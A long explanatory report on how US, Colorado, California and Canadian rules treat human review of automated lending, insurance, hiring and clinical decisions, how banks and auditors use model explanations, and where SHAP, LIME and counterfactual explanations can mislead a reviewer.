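Regulation B does not require a person to review the application, so a lender can use a model to refuse it and generate the letter automatically. The applicant can dispute errors in her credit file, apply again, or sue if the lender gave false reasons or none, but the regulation gives her no right to have a loan officer reconsider her case. Whether the stated reasons are faithful depends largely on the bank's own validation of its models.

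### Medical software that a clinician can check

US law generally treats software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, and the developers of many devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell them. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. The exemption, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, applies only if the software meets all four of these conditions:

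1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its developer intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

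The first condition keeps much medical AI under FDA regulation, however good its explanations are. A program that searches scans for tumours is a device, for example, but one that works from the radiologist's written report can meet that condition. Its status may then depend on whether a clinician can review its reasoning.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026. The agency replaced that version on 29 January. The current version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that developers give clinicians four kinds of information. It is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth condition in other ways.

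The developer should say what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. It should identify the medical information the software needs, how to obtain it and what quality standards it should meet. It should also describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that a clinician can judge whether the data represent her patients. In each case, the software should show relevant facts about the patient and any gaps, such as missing or unexpected input values.

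One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease according to practice guidelines. The software is not for urgent use, and the developer can expect the clinician to have the time and training to understand the guidelines. She can check the list against the guidelines and the patient's record. With a machine learning model, there may be no guideline to consult. She can inspect the inputs and read the validation results, but she cannot retrace how the model got from the inputs to its recommendation. In its guidance, the FDA nevertheless accepts machine learning as a basis for recommendations and asks for the same kinds of information however complex or proprietary the software is. The guidance does not require a feature attribution or set a test of whether an account of the algorithm's logic is faithful.

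The FDA considers automation bias when applying the legal test. It distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where she fails to act because the software did not prompt her. Both become more likely in an emergency, when she has too little time to consider other information. The FDA therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, whatever information it displays. National Law Review notes that the 2022 guidance had considered urgency mainly under the third condition, which concerns recommendations. Urgency can change how the FDA treats otherwise similar software. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from routine data, but the same software remains under its oversight if it predicts an event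 in the next 24 hours.

That cardiovascular example also reflects the FDA's 2026 relaxation of its policy on software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The explanation of the recommendation's basis then matters more, because the clinician has no alternatives on the screen for comparison.

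If software meets the first three conditions, the FDA regulates it as a device, overseeing its safety and effectiveness, only if clinicians cannot review the basis for its recommendations. Otherwise, the law leaves it to each clinician to notice when a recommendation is wrong. The fourth condition depends on what the developer intends the software to let clinicians do, so a product can meet it even if busy clinicians seldom read the explanation.

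### Health insurers must leave denials to a clinician

US health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, lets them use AI in this process but does not allow the software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Any AI tool the insurer uses must also draw on information about the individual patient, not only on data about groups.

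The ban does not cover approvals, so an insurer can let software approve straightforward requests and pass only the rest to a clinician. The clinician then knows that the software did not approve the case she is reviewing. For denials, she is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense.

Unlike the FDA's test, SB 1120 does not depend on an explanation of the software. The clinician can reach her own conclusion from the patient's record, so an unfaithful explanation need not mislead her. But she can also copy the software's recommendation without opening the record. California law separately requires a denial to state the clinical reasons and criteria behind it, and to give the treating provider the name of the professional responsible. These reasons justify the clinician's decision but need not reveal what part the software played, so the patient may not learn that an algorithm flagged her case.

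Other states have set different limits. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for a denial, which could still allow denials to which a clinician contributed very little. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse determination, even in part. Arizona requires the reviewing medical director to exercise independent medical judgment and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. None of these laws covers health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law shields those plans from state insurance regulation.

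### California exempts decisions with real human involvement

California's general rules are regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. Rijo records that the state privacy regulator finalised them in July 2025 and that they received legal approval that September. They cover automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that a business uses to make significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or health care. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only to businesses the privacy law already covers, such as those with annual revenue above about 28 million dollars. The law also exempts personal information that banks collect under federal financial privacy law, so many loan decisions fall outside the regulations and hiring decisions illustrate them better.

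A system counts as ADMT only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement has three parts. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that review. A recruiter who clicks "reject" on every applicant below a certain score fails the second part, even if the software allows her to decide otherwise.

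An employer whose recruiters meet all three parts has no duties to applicants under the ADMT rules, so it does not have to tell them about the system or explain its output. Applicants then have to trust a review that they may not know about. Similarly, a European employer avoids Article 22 of the GDPR by adding meaningful review.

If nobody is involved in this sense, the business must notify people before it uses the system and tell them, on request, how the system processed their information and what output it produced. It must also let them either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. The business chooses which option to offer, so one that prefers to keep every decision automated can offer the appeal. Some uses are exempt from the duty to offer either option. Zweifel-Keegan's examples include tools that only assess an applicant's ability to perform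 and that work without unlawful discrimination.

### Colorado gives people a review after the decision

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. Its start date was postponed from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a federal lawsuit then challenged the law, and the state's attorney general promised not to enforce it while a replacement was pending. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

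The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It covers any system whose output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Having a human make the decision therefore does not exempt a system, although it can in California. When a loan officer in Denver considers a risk score, reads the file and refuses a loan, the law applies if the score affected her decision.

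The refused applicant can ask for a "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, be trained to conduct the review, and consider the relevant primary evidence available. The reviewer must not "default to the system output" and needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors that generated it. Companies do not have to disclose trade secrets for this purpose.

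This is one of the few rules that specify what a reviewer must understand about an output. The reviewer has access to the principal factors, but the explanation may have identified them incorrectly. The duty to consider primary evidence lets the reviewer find errors that no explanation would show. The loan officer would have to look at the payment records as well as the words "missed payments" on a screen.

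Exceptions narrow the right considerably. The company has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Health care organisations covered by federal medical privacy law are exempt from most of the Act except in employment matters, and so are medical devices under FDA oversight. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can still be fixed.

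In Colorado, the company must describe an adverse decision and the system's role in it in plain language within 30 days. A lender may use the refusal notice it already sends under Regulation B if that notice also contains what Colorado requires. Unlike federal law, Colorado's law provides for a human reviewer in lending.

The Colorado Attorney General (2026) proposed detailed rules in August. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the draft would require the company to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, and citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough, much as under Regulation B. The reviewer would have to understand the subject, be free from managerial pressure and, whenever feasible, be independent of the original decision-maker, and could not use ADMT to help with the review. This would prevent a company from checking one model's output with another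 and calling it human review, but it may also deprive reviewers of tools that would help them find mistakes.

The attorney general issued a revised draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on it on 26 October. The statute requires final rules by 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues that the draft goes beyond the statute. He says the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override the decision, but this leaves out the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. The privacy group EPIC complained instead that many of the draft rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility for harm.

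### Canada sets duties by level of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments but not private companies. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or assist officials who make them, so a department cannot avoid it by having an official sign the result. The Treasury Board, which sets management rules for the federal government, revised the directive in June 2025. Private companies are subject to other rules, such as Quebec's privacy law, which lets people learn the main factors behind a fully automated decision and present their case to an employee who can review it. Federally regulated financial institutions must follow supervisory guideline E-23 on model risk.

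Before a department uses a system, it completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The score places the system at one of four levels, from level I, where the potential effects are minor and easily reversible, to level IV, where they are very serious and irreversible.

At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must take part at defined points, and a person must make the final decision. Many European and US rules require human review for certain types of decision, such as those about loans or job applications, but Canada bases the requirement on the estimated harm.

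The department's precautions can lower the estimate. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation measures, the assessment deducts 15% from its raw impact score. A system with a raw score of 55% falls in level III, which runs from 51% to 75%, but the deduction moves it down to level II, where a person doesn't have to make the final decision. The deduction is sensible if the precautions reduce harm, but the points depend on the department's own answers to the questionnaire.

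The directive requires a more detailed explanation than most rules do. When a system at level II or above contributes to the denial of a benefit or service, the department must tell the person in plain language what role the system played, what data it used and where they came from, and what criteria it applied. The department must also report the output, explain how to interpret it, and justify the decision with the principal factors behind it. At level I, a general explanation of common results is enough. The person affected may use the explanation to seek recourse, but the directive does not require the official to base her own decision on it.

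### What counts as proof that review works

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, criticises US public-sector policy for focusing on whether a person can technically intervene before a decision rather than whether that person can exercise meaningful scrutiny. The same criticism applies to most of the rules above, which specify the reviewer's qualifications, powers or conduct but mostly require evidence about the software or the paperwork.

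| Rule | What it requires of the reviewer | What someone must test or record |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | No reviewer | The lender must keep its refusal notices; the regulation sets no test of faithfulness |
| FDA exemption | Nothing directly; the software must make independent review possible | Developers may need usability tests "in some cases" |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed clinician considers the patient's record and decides | The insurer periodically reviews the tool's performance and outcomes |
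| California ADMT rules | Interpret and analyse the output and other relevant information, with authority to change the decision | No required measure of how often reviewers catch errors |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consider primary evidence and do not default to the output | The company keeps records for three years to show compliance |
| Canada's directive | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | The department tests the system and monitors its outcomes |

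The FDA's usability tests could come closest to measuring how well clinicians review recommendations. A developer could give clinicians both good and bad recommendations and record how many of the bad ones they reject. But the guidance does not specify which products need such tests or what result would be good enough. If developers tested only whether clinicians understood the screen, the FDA would learn little about whether they notice mistakes.

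Canada's questionnaire asks whether a system lets officials override its decisions and whether the department logs those overrides. The answers count toward the mitigation score but do not have to meet any standard. A log of overrides is useful for investigating individual cases, but on its own it does not show whether officials changed the right decisions or how many wrong ones they let through.

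Colorado's rule against defaulting to the output addresses the reviewer's behaviour most directly, but the statute does not specify how a company should prove that its reviewers comply. The law firm Seyfarth writes that the August draft would make human review "a staffed, documented process". Documents can show who reviewed a case and what they looked at. They are weaker evidence of how the reviewer reached a conclusion, because someone who defaulted to the output can still write down plausible reasons for it.

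The October draft also presumes that the system's output materially influenced the original decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the outcome was consistent with it. A company can rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption treats correlation as causation, because it applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the system on independent grounds.

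He is right that agreement alone proves little. If a system is correct in 95% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time and a reviewer who accepts everything agrees 100% of the time. An auditor can tell them apart only by looking at the other 5%, and a company often does not know which cases those are. It could plant errors to test reviewers, as the Dutch data protection authority recommends, but none of the six rules requires this.

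## How do auditors and financial supervisors use explanations?

From April 2011, US banks checked their models under SR 11-7, a guidance letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. These two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the same basic sequence, in which developers document a model, independent experts validate and challenge it, staff monitor it in use, and internal auditors inspect the whole process. Explanations can serve as evidence at each step, though rarely as the only evidence.

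### The checks on a credit model

After the bank in the loan example builds its credit model, it enters the model in an inventory and rates its risk. The rating depends on how much business the model affects, what the bank uses it for, how complex it is and how good its data are. A complex model that decides on thousands of loans will rank near the top, and the bank should check it more rigorously than a model that forecasts visits to its branches.

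The developers then document the model's purpose, data, assumptions and limits. A traditional scorecard's table of points fully describes its logic. For a complex model, the developers can add a global explanation that ranks the inputs by influence, typically using a feature attribution averaged over many applicants. This ranking shows later readers what the developers believed the model relied on.

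Next, someone sufficiently independent of the developers validates the model. Among other things, they judge whether the design makes sense, which the guidance calls conceptual soundness. The agencies accept that evaluating the theory behind some models may be impractical, and suggest interpretability measures or a comparison with other models instead. For instance, a validator might learn from an attribution that additional missed payments count in some applicants' favor, which would point to a fault in the data.

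The validator also compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default, about 50 of them should have defaulted. This test, known as outcomes analysis, needs no explanation of the model. But the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the test is weakest for refusals, which are the decisions the loan officer reviews.

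Both tests contribute to "effective challenge", a term from SR 11-7 that the new guidance retains for critical analysis by people who have the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. An attribution gives these reviewers something specific to question. For example, if the time an applicant has spent at one address ranks above missed payments, they can ask the developers to justify the ranking.

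After the launch, staff monitor whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. They can also rerun the attribution to see whether the ranking has shifted. SR 11-7 told banks that monitoring should include analysing overrides, the cases in which staff ignored or reversed a model's output. It treated a high override rate as a sign that the model might need rebuilding, so a low rate would have looked reassuring about the model. European regulators, however, treat a low rate as a possible sign of token review. The monitoring section of the 2026 guidance no longer mentions overrides.

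Internal auditors come last. They generally evaluate whether the bank's checks are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, without repeating the validation themselves. An auditor may therefore read the attribution mainly to see whether the validator examined it properly.

### What an auditor inspects

Auditors get most of their evidence about explanations and reviews from four kinds of record. The reason codes in the table below are short labels that a scoring system attaches to an output to show the main reasons for it.

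| Record | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-attribution report | Whether it covers the current model and recent data, and whether anyone followed up surprising factors | Whether it is faithful to the model |
| Reason codes | Whether they match the reasons in the refusal letters | Whether another method would have produced different reasons |
| Override log | Who changed which outputs, how often and on what grounds | Whether the changes were right, and which errors reviewers let through |
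| Sign-off | Who approved the model or decision, when, and with what authority | How carefully that person looked |

The auditor can also rerun the explanation program on a sample of refused applications. If the reasons match those in the letters, the bank sent applicants what its program produced. But a flawed method can give the same flawed reasons twice, so a match doesn't prove that the reasons are faithful. Some mismatches are harmless, because LIME alters its copies of an application at random and may rank the factors differently on a second run. A bank can prevent such differences by storing the number from which the program generates its random changes.

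Finance professionals expect others to scrutinise their explanations. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty of them, including executives, developers and regulators. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites, and saw a system without them as a liability, however transparent it was. Ease of understanding influenced whether people trusted, used and could defend a system. Earlier research the paper draws on found that such professionals rarely need the full mechanics of a model, but do need an explanation they can use in a file note or a reply to a regulator.

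### Internal audit outside the banks

Banks usually divide these checks among three "lines": the business that runs the model, the risk staff who challenge it, and internal audit. A company outside finance may have no second line for AI, so its internal auditors could be the first people to question a model. *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, an article by Damen, Wiersma and colleagues in a Dutch accounting journal, advises auditors on this situation and uses a small credit model as its example.

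They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on public loan records. The model used nine inputs, including the applicant's age, sex, housing and savings. They held back 200 loans to test it, and it correctly classified 148 of them as good or bad. For one application, the model estimated an 82% probability that the loan was bad. LIME attributed this mainly to the applicant's low checking account balance and youth.

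An auditor can use this explanation to ask whether the lender may lawfully count youth against an applicant. She should not be satisfied if the developers only delete a sensitive input, since other inputs may stand in for it, as Damen and colleagues point out about the applicant's sex. The explanation is less useful for judging the individual loan, because LIME would have produced an equally tidy account for any of the 52 loans that the model got wrong. The article therefore recommends that explanations come with information about the model's accuracy and stability.

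Auditors assess separately whether a control is suitably designed and whether it works in practice. Damen and colleagues regard a missing explanation as a design flaw, which in a risky system may be serious enough to make further testing pointless. Otherwise, the auditor can add SHAP or LIME herself and use it to test the system. She would then be doing the second line's work as well as her own, and could later have to audit a control she supplied. Damen and colleagues, who work for the consulting firm Protiviti, expect internal auditors to need outside experts for this, a service Protiviti sells.

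To assess human oversight, the auditor checks whether reviewers have the tools, authority and expertise to intervene, whether the organisation has trained them to understand the explanations, and whether they can report malfunctions. She also samples logs of the system's decisions, people's interventions and changes to the model. These records would help a deployer show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, although the Act does not require an internal audit.

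### Explainability that the guidelines leave implicit

In their 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues asked how well such checks suit models that are hard to explain. Few national authorities had published guidance on model risk, and what existed tended to focus on models that calculate regulatory capital, the minimum that a bank must fund with its owners' money. The paper reviews six documents:

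- SR 11-7 (2011) and the OCC's model risk handbook for examiners (2021), both from the United States;
- Japan's principles for model risk management (2021);
- the United Arab Emirates' model management standards (2022);
- the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for banks (2023);
- a draft of Canada's guideline E-23 (2023).

Only a couple of supervisors' guidelines on model risk mention explainability explicitly, but many of their requirements presuppose it. Directors need to understand models well enough to challenge them. Developers have to set out a model's logic, and validators have to judge whether it is sound. Under SR 11-7, business staff should be able to question a model's assumptions if its outputs make no sense. If supervisors applied such requirements strictly, deep neural networks might fail them, because nobody can conclusively attribute their outputs to particular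 combinations of inputs.

The guidelines also call for more frequent and intensive checks on riskier models, and complexity raises a model's risk rating. In the UK principles, poor explainability counts towards complexity. An opaque model that makes important decisions therefore faces the strictest demands for explanation, although its decisions are the hardest to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this somewhat ironic, but the policy is defensible because supervisors have good reason to worry most about important models that nobody understands. Banks do not know how much explanation is enough, and the paper argues that guidelines should require them to set an acceptable standard for each use.

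Models from outside suppliers are even harder to check. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. Suppliers may refuse to reveal how a model works or how they trained it, and most financial firms cannot afford to build their own large language models. For supplier models, SR 11-7 allowed banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the outputs, and on comparisons with other models. Japan accepts validation based on the best available information. But the Emirati standards require firms to consider a supplier's model unfit for purpose if they do not fully understand it, which, taken literally, would rule out most commercial language models.

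Another gap the paper identifies is that the guidelines it reviewed do not explicitly cover what a firm owes to people affected by a model's output, such as a simple explanation or a way to complain. But Singapore's separate principles on AI in finance call for channels through which customers can ask about a decision, appeal against it and request a review.

### What has changed since the paper appeared

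Three of the six documents are out of date. Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of E-23 in September 2025, the same month as the paper. The final version applies from 1 May 2027 to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. In the draft, the supervisor had expected validators to ensure that relevant stakeholders could understand a model.

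The United States has moved towards looser guidance. In the bulletin announcing the successor to SR 11-7, the OCC (2026) also lists its model risk handbook as rescinded. The handbook called for a judgment on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use, and for examiners to check whether risk ratings reflected explainability. The new guidance offers interpretability measures only as one practical option for validators.

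The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own. An opinion piece in American Banker predicts that examiners will nevertheless ask how a bank tests such systems and who challenges them.

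Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every bank examination, mostly to gather facts and without prescribing particular practices. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, can use a more structured approach. Their umbrella group published a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers in September, described in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

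The UK principles remain in place. They took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. They cover model identification and rating, governance, development, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk. Applying them to language models is not straightforward. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of this industry forum discussed how the principles apply to prompts and to software that retrieves documents for a model. One member thought that tracking a language model's reasoning could help show how decisions evolved, though the reasoning a model states may not reflect how it reached its answer.

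### Accepting less explanation in return for safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that guidelines could require inherently explainable models for critical decisions, or at least sufficiently informative explanations of opaque ones. A single explanation method may not serve every reader, so a bank might have to use several. It should also justify choosing a complex model by comparing its performance with that of simpler models in various scenarios.

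Supervisors would waive part of the explainability standard for a clearly better model only if the shortfall was limited, and they would consider how risky the use was. In return, the bank would frequently test whether the model's outputs stayed stable, monitor them continuously, and strengthen its data controls and human oversight. It might also install a "circuit breaker" that halts the model automatically in extreme conditions. If a use could seriously harm customers or the bank, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

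This bargain depends on complex models performing better. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the Canadian supervisor and the Global Risk Institute question whether they always do. A bank that cannot show that its complex model performs clearly better would have no case for a waiver.

Models that determine a bank's capital call for more caution, because an error could leave the bank with too little money to absorb losses. The paper proposes allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk or imposing a stricter "output floor". Under Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, a bank weights its assets by risk. Once the floor is fully in force, the total from the bank's own models may not fall below 72.5% of the total from the standard formulas. If the formulas give 100 million euros and the bank's models give 60 million, the bank must use 72.5 million. A supervisor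 could set the floor for an opaque model at 85%, for example, which would raise the figure to 85 million. The bank would keep part of the benefit of a better model, and the floor would limit how far a hidden error could reduce its capital, even if nobody understood the model.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors gives insurers a similar range of options in its July 2025 paper on AI, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. An insurer could use only simple systems, or use complex ones to challenge and refine a traditional model without replacing it. It could also use a complex system with SHAP or LIME, provided it recognises the limits of these tools. If the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, it should consider a simpler model. A system that cannot reliably handle unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

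Both papers also propose human oversight to compensate for poor explanations, which is odd because overseers need explanations to do their job. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves cite the Swiss supervisor FINMA's view that people cannot critically assess results they can neither understand nor explain.

The conditions set by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues partly answer this objection, though they do not address it directly. Because the shortfall must be limited, the reviewer would still have some explanation to work with. Stability tests, output monitoring and circuit breakers do not depend on her understanding the model. She may also have information that the model was not given. A loan officer can compare a payslip with the income on file and correct the entry without knowing how the model uses income. But if every entry is correct and the model estimates the risk of default at 12% when it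 should be 6%, she cannot find the mistake by checking the payslip. Human oversight can therefore make up for a weak explanation much better when the error is in the data than when it is in the model.

Supervisors face the same difficulty when they read a bank's submissions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend training supervisors' staff, and warn that even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand, let alone the methods for explaining opaque ones.

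### Supervisors' doubts about the human in the loop

At roundtables in February 2026, financial firms told the Bank of England that the usual checks would not scale. Several participants said that validators could not keep relying on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. Participants also thought that agentic AI made the idea of a "human in the loop" harder to sustain (Bank of England, 2026).

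Officials then voiced similar doubts. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, questioned human review as a way to govern AI. They suggested that it mattered more for firms to retain overall accountability. The Bank's deputy governor took up the subject in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her as saying that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action agents take.

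Breeden's argument is strongest for systems that act too often or too fast for anyone to approve each step, such as an agent that makes thousands of payments. It is weaker where a loan officer has time to read one applicant's file. Making a senior manager accountable for a system overall does not remove the need for explanations. A manager responsible for a credit model has to know how it behaves across all applicants, and many refused applicants would still be legally entitled to reasons.

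The FSB still supports human oversight. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) describes twelve practices, including explainability and human oversight, on which the FSB began consulting on 10 June. In a July presentation, the FSB (2026) called them a reference for boards and senior managers and said it did not intend to create an international standard.

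In the United States, the OCC (2026) issued a framework on 4 November to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. It mainly covers generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "super intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. AI helped to prepare the document, and the OCC states that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework covers both a human in the loop and a human "on the loop", roughly equivalent to Baum and Laux's gate and switch. A bank may choose between them based on the possible consequences, how easily it could reverse an action, how independently the system acts and how many cases it handles. A bank may consider explainability, among other factors, when it rates the risk of a use. The framework creates no binding requirements, so a bank that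 puts a person on the loop has to persuade its examiners that this person can actually step in.

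## Do the explanations show what the model actually did?

A loan officer who can reverse a refusal needs a reason to do so, and an explanation can fail to give her one in two ways. It may be unfaithful, naming something that did not drive the score. Or it may be faithful but not reveal the error, for example if it names missed payments that the model used but that belong to another person. A better explanation method can fix only the first problem.

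### How a correct attribution can mislead

SHAP divides a score with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint venture among its partners. The calculation compares the applicant with a reference applicant. If there are n factors, the share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of factors that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of factors in the group. v(S) is the model's score for a composite person who has the real applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in the score when factor i switches to the applicant's value after the factors in S have switched. The first bracket is the proportion of all switching orders in which exactly those factors come before i. The sum therefore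 equals the average over all orders that the Wells Fargo procedure calculates.

Suppose a bank's model starts every applicant at a risk score of 20. Low income adds 10 points, high debt adds 10, and having both adds another 30. The bank refuses anyone who scores 40 or more.

| Applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 20 | Approval |
| Low income only | 30 | Approval |
| High debt only | 30 | Approval |
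| Both | 70 | Refusal |

An applicant with both problems gets 70 points, and one with neither gets 20. Low income adds 10 points if it changes first (from 20 to 30) and 40 if it changes after high debt (from 30 to 70). Averaging the two orders gives low income 25 points. High debt also gets 25, and the two shares add up to the gap of 50.

With a better income, the applicant would score 30 instead of 70, and the bank would approve her. But a loan officer who reads "low income: 25 points" may subtract 25 from 70 and conclude that she would score 45 and still be refused. If a payslip then shows that the bank recorded her income wrongly, the officer may not bother to correct it.

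The shares also depend on the reference applicant. If that applicant has high debt but not low income, low income accounts for the whole 40-point gap and debt for none of it, because both applicants have high debt.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Share of low income | Share of high debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| High debt only | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Low income only | 30 | 0 | 40 |

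All three attributions are correct. The first explains why she scores higher than a person with neither problem, and the second explains why she scores higher than a person with the same debt and a better income. The bank would approve each of these reference applicants, so it could defend comparing her with any of the three. A letter with room for one reason could therefore give either income or debt, depending on which comparison the bank used.

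The usual version of SHAP compares the applicant's score with the average score of a group of people, called background data, instead of with the score of a single reference applicant. Someone still has to choose the comparison, but the choice is less visible. If half of the group have neither problem and half have only high debt, low income gets 32.5 points and high debt gets 12.5.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in medicine. A doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. For a patient aged 43, age has a SHAP value of −0.22, and for patients aged 53 the value is about zero. The doctor may infer that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. But in one of the paper's counterexamples, the prediction falls with age although the SHAP values for age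 rise. This can happen because every SHAP value can depend on all the inputs. Making the patient older also changes the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, and a plot of the values for age doesn't show those changes. In another counterexample, similar patients of almost the same age have SHAP values for age with opposite signs.

These inferences are safe if the model is additive, meaning that each input's contribution doesn't depend on the other inputs. The loan model would be additive without the extra 30 points. Low income would then be worth 10 points with or without high debt, and the officer's subtraction would give the right answer. Günther and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect models to be additive in practice, but they show how to measure whether a model is roughly additive among people similar to the person in question.

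### How LIME and counterfactuals work, and where they are unstable

LIME fits a simpler model, usually a linear formula, to altered copies of an application, and the formula's coefficients are the explanation. Copies that closely resemble the original application count for more in the fit.

In the loan example, the coefficients depend on how wide a neighbourhood the analyst chooses. If all four combinations of income and debt count equally, the best linear fit gives each factor 25 points and predicts 62.5 for the applicant, whose real score is 70. If copies that differ from her in both factors get almost no weight, the fit gives each factor about 40 points. This narrower fit correctly predicts the effect of removing either problem alone, but it predicts a risk of about −10 for someone with neither. The coefficients also vary randomly between runs, even when the width stays the same.

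A bank can at least measure how well LIME's linear formula fits its real model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines LIME's local faithfulness as the average squared gap between the two over the neighbourhood around the case being explained. A large gap suggests that the formula's coefficients don't describe the model the bank actually uses.

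A counterfactual program looks for the smallest change by trying altered applications on the model, so its result is exactly true of the model. But many such results are true at once. The applicant with a score of 70 would have succeeded with either a higher income or less debt. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the analyst measures distance, such as how much extra income is treated as equal to one more year in a job. Many programs also search by rules of thumb and return a close alternative instead of the closest.

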